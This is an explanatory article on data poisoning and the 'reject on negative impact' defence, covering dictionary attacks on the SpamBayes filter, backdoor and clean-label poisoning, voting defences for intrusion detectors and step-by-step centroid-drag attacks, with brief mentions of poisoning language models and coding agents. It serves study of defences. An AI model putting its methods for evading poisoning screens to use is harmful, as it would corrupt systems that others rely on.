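# Reject on Negative Impact: Screening Training Data by Its Effect on Held-Out Performance, and How Poisoning Attacks Evade It

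## Data poisoning and the idea of judging training data by its effect

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Reject on negative impact (RONI) is a defence against it. The defender trains one model with a doubtful example and one without it, compares them on held-out labelled data, and rejects the example if it makes the model noticeably worse. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues introduced the test in 2008 to protect email filters, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues worked it out in more detail in *The security of machine learning* (2010).

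### How outsiders get into the training data

A spam filter is a classifier that labels each email as spam or legitimate. It learns its rules from labeled emails during training, when a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. The filter that Nelson and colleagues studied counts the words in these emails and gives each word a spam score, which is high if the word appears mostly in spam and low if it appears mostly in legitimate mail. To classify a new message, the filter combines the scores of its words.

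An email filter can fit the emails it trained on and still misclassify new ones, so matching the training labels is weak evidence that it works. Developers therefore keep some labelled emails out of training, called the validation set, and count how many the trained model classifies correctly.

Spam changes, so a filter that never retrains becomes less accurate. Nelson and colleagues imagine an organisation that retrains its filter every week or so on the mail its staff have received, so anyone who can email the organisation can add an example to its training data. If the organisation trains on everything, the attacker's emails are included automatically. If staff label a training set by hand, the emails are included, correctly labelled as spam. Even if the filter retrains only on its own mistakes, an attacker may be able to write messages that it misclassifies.

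Poisoning changes the spam filter itself, and so changes what happens to other people's mail, whereas the older trick of evasion disguises a single message to get it past an unchanged filter. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where only poisoning would work. A software developer wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The developer can't edit the app, but may well be able to submit samples to the detector's training set.

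Data poisoning extends beyond email. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, built to learn language from its users, picked up offensive statements, which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) counts as a real-world case of poisoning. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

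### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

Poisoning attacks differ mainly in which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes an attack in terms of the inputs on which the attacker wants errors and the inputs on which the model should behave as before.

Indiscriminate poisoning aims to raise the error rate across ordinary inputs, so the attacker wants to preserve little or nothing of the model's normal performance. For example, an attacker sends an organisation emails that contain an entire English dictionary. The spam filter trains on them as spam, gives every common word a worse score, and starts sending ordinary mail to the spam folder. The attacker can profit from this because a user who keeps losing real mail will probably switch the filter off, which lets the attacker's advertisements through.

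Targeted poisoning aims to change the output on chosen inputs while leaving other outputs alone. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival firm, its products and its employees. When the bid arrives, the filter marks it as spam, while the rest of the customer's mail comes through much as usual. Such an attacker has good reason to keep the side effects small. Suciu and colleagues measure them by dividing the poisoned model's performance by the clean model's. Few people would notice a filter's accuracy falling from 95% to 94%, which is a ratio of about 0.99.

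A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. To put a backdoor in a street-sign classifier, an attacker might add training pictures of stop signs that have a small coloured patch in one corner and are labelled as speed limits. The trained model still classifies clean stop signs correctly, but it classifies those with the patch as speed limits. The attacker has to tamper with the training data and later with the sign that the deployed model classifies.

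Any defence that relies on measured performance will detect some of these attacks more easily than others. A dictionary email worsens the filter's performance on almost any sample of ordinary mail, but the contractor's emails may not worsen it at all on mail unrelated to the bid. Nelson and colleagues found that their test could not tell such emails from innocent ones.

### Judging a point by its looks or by its effect

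Data sanitisation is the removal of suspect examples before training, often by looking for points that sit far from the rest of the data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes several versions, including one that discards points too far from their class's average and another that discards points too far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. The defender sets the cutoff to remove a fixed share of the data, such as the most unusual 5% of each class.

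A data point's distance from other data doesn't reliably show how much it influences the model, since an unusual point can have little effect and one that closely resembles clean data can have a large effect. The approach still rests on a reasonable idea, which is that poison resembling clean data should hardly change the model, so an attacker who wants results will have to place points somewhere unusual.

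A toy filter with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the filter uses only the number of exclamation marks in an email, and sets its cutoff halfway between the legitimate training email with the most and the spam training email with the fewest. It has trained on three legitimate emails, with 1, 2 and 3 exclamation marks, and three spam emails, with 7, 8 and 9. The cutoff is 5. Two more emails then arrive, both labelled spam:

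- An email with 40 exclamation marks lies 32 away from the average spam email. Adding it to the training data leaves the cutoff at exactly 5.
- An email with 4 exclamation marks lies only 4 away from the average. Adding it drags the cutoff down to 3.5, and from then on every legitimate email with 4 exclamation marks goes to the spam folder.

A screen based on distance from the class average would discard the harmless email long before the harmful one.

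In real data, unusual points can be harmless and harmful points can look normal. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) points out that outlier detection can pick out benign outliers. Koh and colleagues showed that it can also miss poisoned points. They placed some in tight clusters, so that each had close neighbours and passed the neighbour test, and chose others by solving an optimisation problem with evading the detectors as a constraint. With poison amounting to 3% of the clean data, their attacks raised a linear classifier's error on a spam dataset from 3% to 24%, despite sanitisation. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a poison that survived eleven data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. They recommend auditing the trained model as well. This gives some support to judging data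 by its effect, though auditing a finished model is different from scoring individual training points.

RONI does the scoring. The example under examination is the candidate point, $x$, which includes its label. The defender has some training data to add it to, the base set $T$, and a validation set $V$, which Barreno and colleagues call a "quiz set". Write $P_V(S)$ for the performance on $V$ of a model trained on $S$; for a spam filter this could simply be the share of validation emails that it labels correctly. The marginal impact of the candidate is then

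$$\Delta(x) = P_V(T \cup \{x\}) - P_V(T).$$

A negative value means harm. The defender picks a rejection threshold $\tau$, the largest drop in performance that seems tolerable, and refuses $x$ if $\Delta(x) < -\tau$. (NIST describes the same procedure but expands the acronym as "Region of Non-Interest", which is a slip.)

In the toy example, suppose the validation set contains ten legitimate emails, three with 4 exclamation marks and seven with fewer, and ten spam emails with 6 or more each. The filter trained on the base set classifies all 20 correctly. Adding the 40-mark email to the training set doesn't change that, so its marginal impact is 0. Adding the 4-mark email instead lowers the number correct to 17, so its marginal impact is −0.15. At a threshold of 0.05, the defender admits the 40-mark email and rejects the 4-mark one, which is the opposite of the choice based on distance.

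The rule ignores the sender's motive, so it would reject the 4-mark email even if it were genuine spam. This can help, since Barreno and colleagues found signs that some innocent emails do a filter more harm than good. But they also worry that the rule could slow learning, because a new style of spam may look more like ordinary mail to the filter than like known spam, and so be rejected when training on it would be most useful.

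Marginal impact also depends on the base set. If the toy base set had already contained one spam email with 4 exclamation marks, the cutoff would have been at 3.5 from the start, and adding a second such email would have had an impact of 0 instead of causing harm.

The rule also works only if the harm is large enough to measure. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) suggests that this may not hold much beyond spam. One email can contain a whole dictionary and so do visible damage, but in many other settings a single point barely changes the model. The harm must also affect inputs that the validation set represents, and an attacker with a narrow target will try to avoid affecting those.

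### What the attacker knows and controls

Whether a screen holds up depends a good deal on how capable the attacker is assumed to be, and security researchers tend to assume a very capable one. Barreno and colleagues, who would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one, assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and, in many cases, part or all of the training set.

An attacker who knows the learning algorithm, base set, validation set and threshold used in RONI can run the test privately and submit only the points that pass. An attacker who lacks some of this knowledge can often use substitutes. Cinà and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to collect similar data, train a stand-in model on it and craft poison against that model, in the hope that the poison also works on the real one. Substitutes are easy to get for a spam filter, since large collections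 of email and the code of several filters are public.

The validation set is probably the hardest of the four for an attacker to obtain. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) excludes attacks that need the test data, because test data are often proprietary. Koh and colleagues do let their attacker see the test set, partly because an attacker with a particular goal chooses the inputs to be misclassified and so knows them in advance, while the defender may not know them.

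Keeping the threshold secret seems to offer little protection. The attacker in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) knows the training data, the features, the model and its objective, but not which defence is in place. Designing the attack to be inconspicuous was enough to get it past existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests its own filter against a stronger attacker, one who knows exactly how the filter works.

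An attacker's control over the features, labels and number of poisoned points is separate from the attacker's knowledge. Suciu and colleagues stress that an attacker can usually change only some features. In the spam setting of Nelson and colleagues, the attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over the headers.

Attackers also often can't choose the labels. Someone can submit a file to a malware detector's training set, but the detector's engineers decide whether to call it malicious. Attacks that work under this restriction are called clean-label poisoning, and the restriction is weaker than it sounds. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The harmless message is correctly labeled legitimate, but a filter that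 only checks which words are present can't distinguish it from the spam.

Researchers usually state the amount of poison as a share of the training data. Nelson and colleagues needed 1% of the messages to make a filter useless, and Koh and colleagues stop at 3% because real attackers may control only a small fraction of the data. For large language models, the number of poisoned documents may be a better measure than their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents compromised models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. An attacker could publish that many web pages without controlling a noticeable percentage of the internet.

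The defender usually knows much less. In the setting of *TraceGuard*, the defender doesn't know whether the data contain any poison, how many points are poisoned or what behaviour the attacker wants. Not knowing the attacker's goal is the main difficulty for RONI, because the defender has to choose the validation emails without knowing which email the attacker wants to block.

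## Reject on negative impact in the SpamBayes spam filter

The name "Reject On Negative Impact" (RONI) seems to come from a 2008 workshop paper by Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. Nelson notes in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) that Udam Saini, a co-author of the workshop paper, discussed a preliminary version of the test in a 2008 master's thesis. Most of the workshop paper is about attacks, and five short paragraphs near the end present RONI as a defense that works against one of those attacks.

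The attacks targeted SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. The group chose it partly because it relies on machine learning alone. BogoFilter and the filter in the Thunderbird email program use the same learning algorithm, so similar attacks should work on them. SpamAssassin also uses the algorithm but combines its result with hand-written rules, which would probably reduce the damage.

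### How SpamBayes scores an email

SpamBayes breaks an email into words and word-like pieces, such as parts of web addresses. It records which of them occur and ignores how often and in what order. Suppose the training data contain $N_S$ spam emails and $N_L$ legitimate ones, and that the word $w$ occurs in $N_S(w)$ of the spam emails and $N_L(w)$ of the legitimate ones. The word's raw spam score compares how common it is in each kind of mail:

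$$P(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_L(w)/N_L}$$

A word that occurs in 10% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail scores 0.10/0.12, or about 0.83. A word that occurs only in spam scores 1, even if the filter has seen it just once. That is too much confidence to place in one email, so SpamBayes pulls every score towards a neutral 0.5, and pulls harder when it has seen the word less. With the default settings, and with $N(w)$ for the number of training emails that contain the word, the final score is

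$$f(w) = \frac{0.5 + N(w)\,P(w)}{1 + N(w)}.$$

A word seen in one spam email and nowhere else now scores 0.75, and a word seen in 50 spam emails and nowhere else scores 0.99. A word the filter has never seen scores exactly 0.5. Without the adjustment, any word found only in legitimate mail would score 0, and since the filter in effect multiplies word scores together, a spammer could get a message delivered by including one such word.

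To classify a new email, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It then combines their scores with Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent pieces of evidence. If the chosen words have scores $f_1, \dots, f_n$, the filter calculates

$$S = 1 - F_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_i \ln f_i\Big), \qquad L = 1 - F_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_i \ln (1-f_i)\Big),$$

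where $F_{2n}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom. $S$ is close to 1 when the words point strongly to spam, and $L$ is close to 1 when they point strongly to legitimate mail. The email's overall score is $(1 + S - L)/2$, which always lies between 0 and 1. By default SpamBayes delivers an email as legitimate if the score is 0.15 or less, marks it as spam if the score is above 0.9, and labels it "unsure" in between.

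An attack that gets legitimate email marked unsure harms the user nearly as much as one that gets it marked spam, because the user still has to go looking for the email.

### The dictionary attack

The dictionary attack raises the spam scores of ordinary words. Nelson points out that including one word in the attack email doesn't reduce the effect of including another, and that raising a word's score will hardly ever make an email look less like spam. So the attacker does best by including every word there is. No real email can contain every word, but one containing a whole dictionary comes fairly close.

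The formulas above show how much this can change. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam emails, and the attacker gets 100 dictionary emails into the training data, all correctly labelled as spam. The counts below are invented.

| Word | Legitimate emails containing it | Spam emails containing it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tarpaulin | 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
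| agenda | 50 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| please | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The attack hardly affects "please", because 100 more emails make little difference to a word that already occurs in thousands. "Tarpaulin" goes from mild evidence of legitimate mail to strong evidence of spam. If the informative words in a legitimate email are ten like "tarpaulin" and ten like "agenda", the attack raises the email's overall score from almost 0 to almost 1, so SpamBayes marks it as spam instead of delivering it. The attacker faces a trade-off, because the rare words whose scores are easiest to move are also the least likely to appear in future mail.

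The general idea was a few years old. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) distinguishes attempts to get spam delivered from attempts to make a filter treat innocent words as signs of spam. As an example of the second kind, it describes a 2004 report in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter.

The Berkeley group tested three sources of words. The first was the Aspell spell-checker's English dictionary, with 98,568 words. The second was a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an old internet discussion system. For the third, they simulated the ideal attack, in which the email contains every possible word. The mail came from a public collection of 92,189 emails, compiled for spam research and based on messages from the energy company Enron.

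The 1% of training mail that made the filter useless was 101 attack emails in a half-spam inbox of 10,000 messages. According to Nelson, the filter then misclassified 96% of legitimate mail under the ideal attack, 37% under the Usenet list attack and 18% under the Aspell dictionary attack. The Usenet list probably did more damage than the dictionary because it includes slang and common misspellings that people use in their emails. An attack using only the list's 25,000 most frequent words caused 19% of legitimate mail to be misclassified, about the same as the whole dictionary. Changing the size of the inbox or the proportion of spam in it made little difference.

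Describing the attack as 1% of the training mail understates the attacker's effort, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. When the Aspell emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained seven times as many words as the rest of the inbox combined, so each was about as long as 340 ordinary emails.

Nelson doubts that leaving very long emails out of training would be enough, even though fewer than 1% of the legitimate emails in the collection had over 5,000 words. The people who prepared the collection had removed many attachments, so real mail may well be longer. An attacker could also split the dictionary over several shorter emails, or pick words more carefully, as the 25,000-word list shows.

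It is less clear whether spammers were using such attacks. Nelson reprints four messages that colleagues received between 2006 and 2010, which consist of mostly unrelated words and advertise nothing. They look a lot like poisoning attempts, but Nelson had not seen enough of them to poison a large commercial filter.

### The original algorithm

In the first version of RONI, Nelson and colleagues randomly drew a base set of just 20 emails and a validation set of just 50 from the mail already available for training. About half of each set was spam. They trained SpamBayes on the base set with and without the candidate email, and counted how many more validation emails it got wrong with the candidate included. They did this five times with fresh samples and compared the average with the rejection threshold.

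Averaging matters because 20 emails are a tiny sample, and the same candidate can look harmless with one base set and damaging with another. Suppose adding a candidate makes the filter lose 9, 6, 8, 5 and 7 legitimate emails in the five trials. The average loss is 7, so a defender who tolerates a loss of 5 would reject the candidate, even though the loss in one trial was exactly 5.

The group ran the test on 120 ordinary spam emails and 105 dictionary attack emails (seven variants of the attack, tested 15 times each). Every attack email reduced the number of legitimate validation emails that the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those two numbers rejects all the attack emails and none of the ordinary spam.

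A validation set of 50 emails contains about 25 legitimate ones, so a single dictionary email made the filter lose more than a quarter of them.

The experiment was small, though, and the authors call it preliminary. Zero false rejections in 120 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. All the ordinary candidates were spam, so the experiment did not measure how often RONI would reject legitimate mail. The perfect score shows only that a suitable threshold existed. A defender who had seen no attack emails would have known about the 4.4 but not the 6.8, and would have had to guess how far above 4.4 to set the threshold.

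### Why the dictionary attack suits the test

A base set of only 20 emails exaggerates the effect of any one candidate in SpamBayes. Most of the words in a validation email don't occur in those 20 emails, so they score 0.5 and the filter ignores them. Adding a dictionary email to the base set as spam raises the score of every unseen word it contains to 0.75, which counts as evidence of spam. If the dictionary email contains a word that had occurred once, in a legitimate email, that word's score goes from 0.25 to 0.48, and the filter now ignores it. As a result, the filter has much more evidence that the validation email is spam and has lost much of the evidence that it is legitimate.

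An ordinary spam email has the same effect, but only on the few hundred words in it. This is presumably why training on some ordinary spam reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by as much as 4.4.

The dictionary attack is also easy to detect by testing one email at a time. Each email contains the whole attack and the other hundred repeat it, so a defender who tests one sees the kind of damage that all of them would do. The same test would find much less if the harm came only from many different emails acting together. A dictionary email's damage also shows up in almost any validation set, unlike the damage from the contractor's emails.

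### The 2010 version

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), a survey, still describes RONI as blocking dictionary attacks completely. After the first experiment, Barreno and colleagues ran a larger one with a more careful version of the test, which supports this claim better.

They started from an inbox of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and used base and validation sets of 100 messages each. They used three such pairs of sets in each trial and ran five trials for each inbox. Their main improvement was a new way to choose the threshold. They set aside 25 legitimate and 25 spam emails from the inbox as a calibration set and measured the impact of each one as if it were a candidate, which shows how much the filter's performance changes when it trains on normal mail. They set the threshold at three standard deviations below the median of these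 impacts, so the defender no longer needs attack examples to choose it.

They also measured the effects on legitimate mail and on spam separately, and rejected a candidate if the filter got significantly worse at classifying either. This matters because dictionary emails make everything look more like spam, which helps the filter recognise spam but makes it misclassify more legitimate mail. In an inbox where 1% of the messages were Aspell emails, the share of legitimate mail classified correctly fell from 97% to 66%, while the share of spam classified correctly rose from 80% to 98%. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy would drop only from 88.5% to 82%, so a defender who measured only overall accuracy would miss most of the damage to legitimate mail.

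RONI rejected every dictionary email, and each was more than five standard deviations from the median, well beyond the threshold. The table shows the share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly with and without the defence. In the first three rows, attack emails made up 1% of the inbox.

| Words in the attack emails | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible word (simulated) | 4.6% | 95% |
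| Usenet list | 47% | 95% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| No attack | 97% | 95% |

The right-hand column is the same in every row because RONI removed all the poison from every attack. The last row shows the effect of using RONI when there is no attack. In a test on 1,000 ordinary messages, RONI wrongly rejected 2.8% of the legitimate emails and 3.1% of the spam. The filter then classified slightly less legitimate mail correctly, but it labelled most of the difference "unsure" and marked only 0.3% of legitimate mail as spam.

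More surprisingly, losing some of its training data raised the share of spam the filter recognised from 80% to 87%. Barreno and colleagues suggest that some innocent emails resemble attack emails and confuse the filter in a similar way. So not all the false rejections did harm, although a user who cares mainly about not missing real mail would probably still prefer the 97%.

Both versions of RONI take their base and validation sets from mail the organisation already has, which makes sense if any poison is in the new batch. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* (2018) distinguishes this case from a harder one, where the attack emails are already mixed into the first training set and the defender doesn't know which they are. RONI would be less reliable there, because a dictionary email already in the base set would hide much of the harm done by the next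 one, as happened with the second 4-mark email in the toy filter.

### Adjusting the cutoffs instead

Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that leaves the attack emails in the training data. They reasoned that a dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. If the scores rise by similar amounts, spam will still score higher than legitimate mail, and the filter only needs new cutoffs to replace 0.15 and 0.9.

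This dynamic threshold defence splits the training data in half, trains a filter on one half and uses it to score the emails in the other. For each possible cutoff $t$, the defender counts the spam emails that score below $t$, written $N_{S,<}(t)$, and the legitimate emails that score above it, $N_{L,>}(t)$. These are the emails on the wrong side of the cutoff. The share of them that are spam is

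$$g(t) = \frac{N_{S,<}(t)}{N_{S,<}(t) + N_{L,>}(t)}.$$

When the cutoff is low, almost no spam falls below it, so $g(t)$ is near 0. As the cutoff goes up, $g(t)$ rises towards 1. The defender puts the lower cutoff where $g(t)$ is 0.05 and the upper one where it is 0.95. The group also tried 0.10 and 0.90, which gives a narrower band of unsure emails.

With this defence, the filter never marked a legitimate email as spam, and marked only a moderate number as unsure, in attacks of up to 10% of the inbox. But it also marked nearly all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up just 1% of the inbox, so it saved the user very little work. With RONI, the filter in the 2010 experiment still marked 87% of spam as spam.

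The likely reason for the failure is that the scores don't all rise together. In the invented example above, "tarpaulin" starts with a lower spam score than "please" and ends with a much higher one. In the same way, an email full of unusual names and technical terms can end up scoring higher than real spam, and no cutoff will then separate the two. The defence takes far less computation than the 2008 version of RONI, because it adds one round of training for the whole inbox instead of five pairs of small ones for every new email.

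## Screening training data for intrusion detectors

An intrusion detector watches a network or computer for attacks. The older kind compares traffic with signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks, so it misses attacks that nobody has catalogued. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything too different. Its weakness, like the spam filter's, is that outsiders send the traffic it trains on. If that traffic contains an attack, the detector learns to treat the attack as normal and raises no alarm when it happens again.

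RONI needs labelled data to measure performance, but a defender training an intrusion detector usually has none. A university web server can receive 775,000 packets (the small units in which networks carry data) in about four days, far too many to label by hand. One proposal was to test each newly trained detector on a collection of known intrusions. Ciocarlie (2010), in *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors*, objects that this still requires labels, and that new attacks tend to look different from known ones. According to *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026), developers of detectors that train only on normal traffic still generally assume that the training data are entirely clean.

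### Letting models from different hours vote

*Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) starts from the observation that most attacks are brief. A worm may flood a server for hours until administrators patch or disconnect the infected machines. If the defender cuts a long recording of traffic into short slices, any one attack should appear in only a few of them.

The defender trains a small detector, called a micro-model, on each slice, and then tests every packet against all the micro-models. Let $L_{j,i}$ be 1 if micro-model $i$ calls packet $j$ abnormal and 0 if it calls it normal. The packet's score is

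$$\text{score}(j) = \frac{\sum_i w_i L_{j,i}}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where the weights $w_i$ are either all equal or proportional to the number of packets in each slice. The defender discards packets that score above a voting threshold $V$ and trains the final detector on the rest.

Suppose an attack appears in 5 of 100 slices. The micro-models trained on those five slices accept it, but if the other 95 reject it, its score is 0.95 and the defender discards it. More generally, the vote removes an attack if the share of micro-models it has poisoned is below $1 - V$ and all the others classify it as abnormal.

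The group tested this on 500 hours of traffic to three servers. They trained 100 micro-models, each on a three-hour slice of the first 300 hours, and used them to clean the next 100 hours. They then trained a final detector on the cleaned traffic and tested it on the last 100 hours. They used two existing detectors: Anagram, which looks for unfamiliar short sequences of bytes, and Payl, which looks for unusual byte frequencies in packets of a given length.

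| Detector | Server | Attack packets detected, before and after cleaning | False alarms, before and after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram | www1 | 0% → 100% | 0.07% → 0.10% |
| Anagram | www | 0% → 100% | 0.01% → 0.34% |
| Anagram | lists | 0% → 100% | 0.04% → 0.10% |
| Payl | www1 | 0% → 77% | 0.84% → 6.64% |
| Payl | www | 40% → 61% | 6.02% → 10.43% |
| Payl | lists | 64% → 87% | 64.14% → 2.40% |

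Anagram detected nothing at first because the training traffic contained the same attacks as the test traffic. Cleaning the training traffic fixed this completely, but on www1 even a 0.10% false alarm rate means about 775 packets, compared with 99 real attack packets. The group proposes sending suspicious packets to a closely monitored copy of the server, which checks whether they do any harm. One such copy takes 44 times as long to process a request, but Anagram would divert so few packets on www1 that the average delay would rise by only about 4%.

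These are best-case figures, because the group chose the voting threshold that gave the highest detection rate. That required knowing which test packets were attacks, which a defender is assumed not to know. The recorded traffic contained only four types of attack, all aimed at the same forum software, although the cleaned detectors also caught several well-known worms that the group added.

In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating* (2009), Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues chose the threshold without labels. They look only at disputed packets, which at least one micro-model flags as abnormal. If $p(V)$ is the share of disputed packets that a threshold of $V$ would admit, they choose the $V$ that maximises $p(V) - V$, which balances admitting more disputed packets against keeping the threshold low. They also set the length of each slice automatically,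 ending it once new byte sequences become rare. With both settings automatic, Anagram detected 93% of attack packets on www1, with 0.16% false alarms, and matched the hand-tuned result on lists.

Voting screens a packet by checking whether models trained on traffic from different times agree that it is normal. Unlike RONI, it does not measure whether training on the packet would worsen performance on held-out data, so it is closer to outlier detection. Cretu and colleagues deliberately discard harmless oddities, such as the random part of a web cookie, which RONI's test gives no reason to reject. Voting also takes much less computation, since 100 small models can classify millions of packets, whereas RONI must retrain for every candidate.

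### An attack in every slice

A patient attacker can defeat the vote by sending the same attack for weeks. Cretu and colleagues tested this by adding one attack packet to every slice and to the traffic being cleaned. With $V$ at 0.35, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to 29% on www1, 38% on www and 36% on lists. Most of the attacks it still caught were presumably of other types. False alarms stayed level or fell slightly, so an operator watching the alarms would have seen nothing wrong.

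The attacker does, however, have to repeat recognisably similar content. The group also tested 2,100 samples of attack code from a tool that disguises each copy differently, putting 20 in every slice and 100 in the traffic being cleaned. Every micro-model classified all 100 as abnormal, because on average 82% of their byte sequences had not appeared in its training slice.

Updating the detector shortens the attacker's wait. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues keep the 25 most recent micro-models, covering about 75 hours, and drop the oldest whenever they add a new one, which lets the detector adapt. When they switched to traffic recorded months later, the updating detector's alarm rate soon dropped below 1%, while a frozen detector's rate stayed at about 7%. But if $V$ is 0.35 and every slice has equal weight, an attack needs to be in only 17 of the 25 slices, or about two days of traffic, to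 survive the vote.

The group admits that it can't tell a slow attack from a legitimate change in traffic. Some more recent work sets the problem aside. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), for example, presents a detector that adapts to changing traffic but excludes deliberately caused drift from its threat model.

Cretu and colleagues propose that each site train an extra model on the packets its own vote discarded and share that model with other sites. If one site has caught an attack that another has learned as normal, the second can use the shared model to remove the attack. The researchers poisoned one server at a time and left the other two clean. Sharing raised the average detection rate on the poisoned servers from about 50% to 100%.

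The quick way to do this is to delete from the poisoned model every byte sequence that also appears in the other sites' models of discarded traffic. This took less than half a minute but roughly doubled the false alarms, because traffic that is strange at one site may be routine at another. The slower way is to check the original packets again and retrain, which took 11 to 33 minutes and brought false alarms back to about the level of an unpoisoned detector. Both methods require at least one site that escaped the attack, and a dishonest participant could share a model that makes innocent traffic look abnormal.

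### Dragging the centre of a detector that keeps learning

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, point out another way to evade the vote when the detector keeps updating. An attacker who knows the current micro-models can shift what the next one learns by sending packets that all of them accept. Kloft and Laskov don't analyse this attack in detail, but they work out the mathematics of a similar one on a simpler detector.

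Their detector represents each web request as a point in space, for example by counting its three-byte sequences. The detector's centre $c$ is the average of $n$ training points, and it raises an alarm at any request further than a fixed radius $r$ from the centre. It starts with clean data. After that, it learns from every request it accepts and ignores those it rejects. In the version that is easiest to analyse, each accepted request $x_i$ moves the centre a little towards itself:

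$$c_{i+1} = c_i + \frac{1}{n}(x_i - c_i).$$

The attacker wants the detector to accept a request $A$ that currently lies outside the sphere. Sending $A$ now would raise an alarm, so the best strategy is to first send a request just inside the edge of the sphere, on the line from the centre to $A$. The detector accepts it and moves its centre by $r/n$ towards $A$. The attacker then repeats this from the new edge. After $i$ such requests, the centre has moved $i/n$ radii. If $n$ is 1,000 and $A$ lies 0.2 radii outside the sphere, 200 requests are enough to make the detector accept $A$.

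A detector that keeps all its training data is much harder to move, because each new point counts for less as the training set grows. The displacement is at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$ radii, so moving the centre by five radii would take about 147,000 requests instead of 5,000. But such a detector also adapts very slowly to real changes, which defeats the purpose of online learning.

Kloft and Laskov found that the attacker still makes linear progress when each new request replaces the training point most similar to it, even though this keeps the training set varied. They attacked this version with 20 real exploits, using a training set of 250 requests recorded at a German research institute. The attacker needed poisoned requests equal to 2% to 35% of the training set, or about 5 to 88 requests.

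### Halting learning when false alarms rise

So far the attacker has supplied all the new traffic, which is rarely realistic. Suppose instead that a share $\nu$ of new requests comes from the attacker and the rest are normal. When the centre has moved by $D$ radii, the next request pushes it further by $\nu/n$ on average, while normal traffic pulls it back by $(1-\nu)D/n$. The two balance when $D = \nu/(1-\nu)$, so the expected displacement $E(D_i)$ after $i$ requests obeys

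$$E(D_i) \le \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can therefore expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. The vote gives much weaker protection against long attacks.

The bound assumes that the detector keeps accepting all normal requests, even after the centre has moved away from some of them. A real detector would reject any that ended up outside the sphere. Those requests would no longer pull the centre back, so the centre would move faster. They would also raise false alarms, which the operator could measure.

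Kloft and Laskov therefore set a limit $\alpha$ on the share of normal requests that raise an alarm. If false alarms pass the limit, the operator halts learning, and in their analysis restores a safe earlier centre. The expected displacement then satisfies

$$E(D_i) \le \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\nu$ at 5% and $\alpha$ at 0.5%, this limit is 0.058 radii, slightly more than the earlier bound of 0.053. It is useful because, unlike the earlier bound, it applies to a detector that rejects normal requests outside its sphere.

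Both bounds also assume that normal requests are independent draws from a fixed distribution whose average is the original centre and that is symmetric along the direction of the attack. They describe the average outcome, although the variation around it shrinks as the training set grows and the false alarm limit gets smaller. The fixed distribution is the most awkward assumption, because the usual reason for online learning is that traffic changes.

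Still, the predictions closely matched simulations using the recorded requests. The 20 exploits lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the sphere, so an attacker should need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For the furthest exploit, the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. For the nearest, it succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%. Sending that much traffic to a popular site would be expensive, but a quiet server is less protected because the same share amounts to fewer requests.

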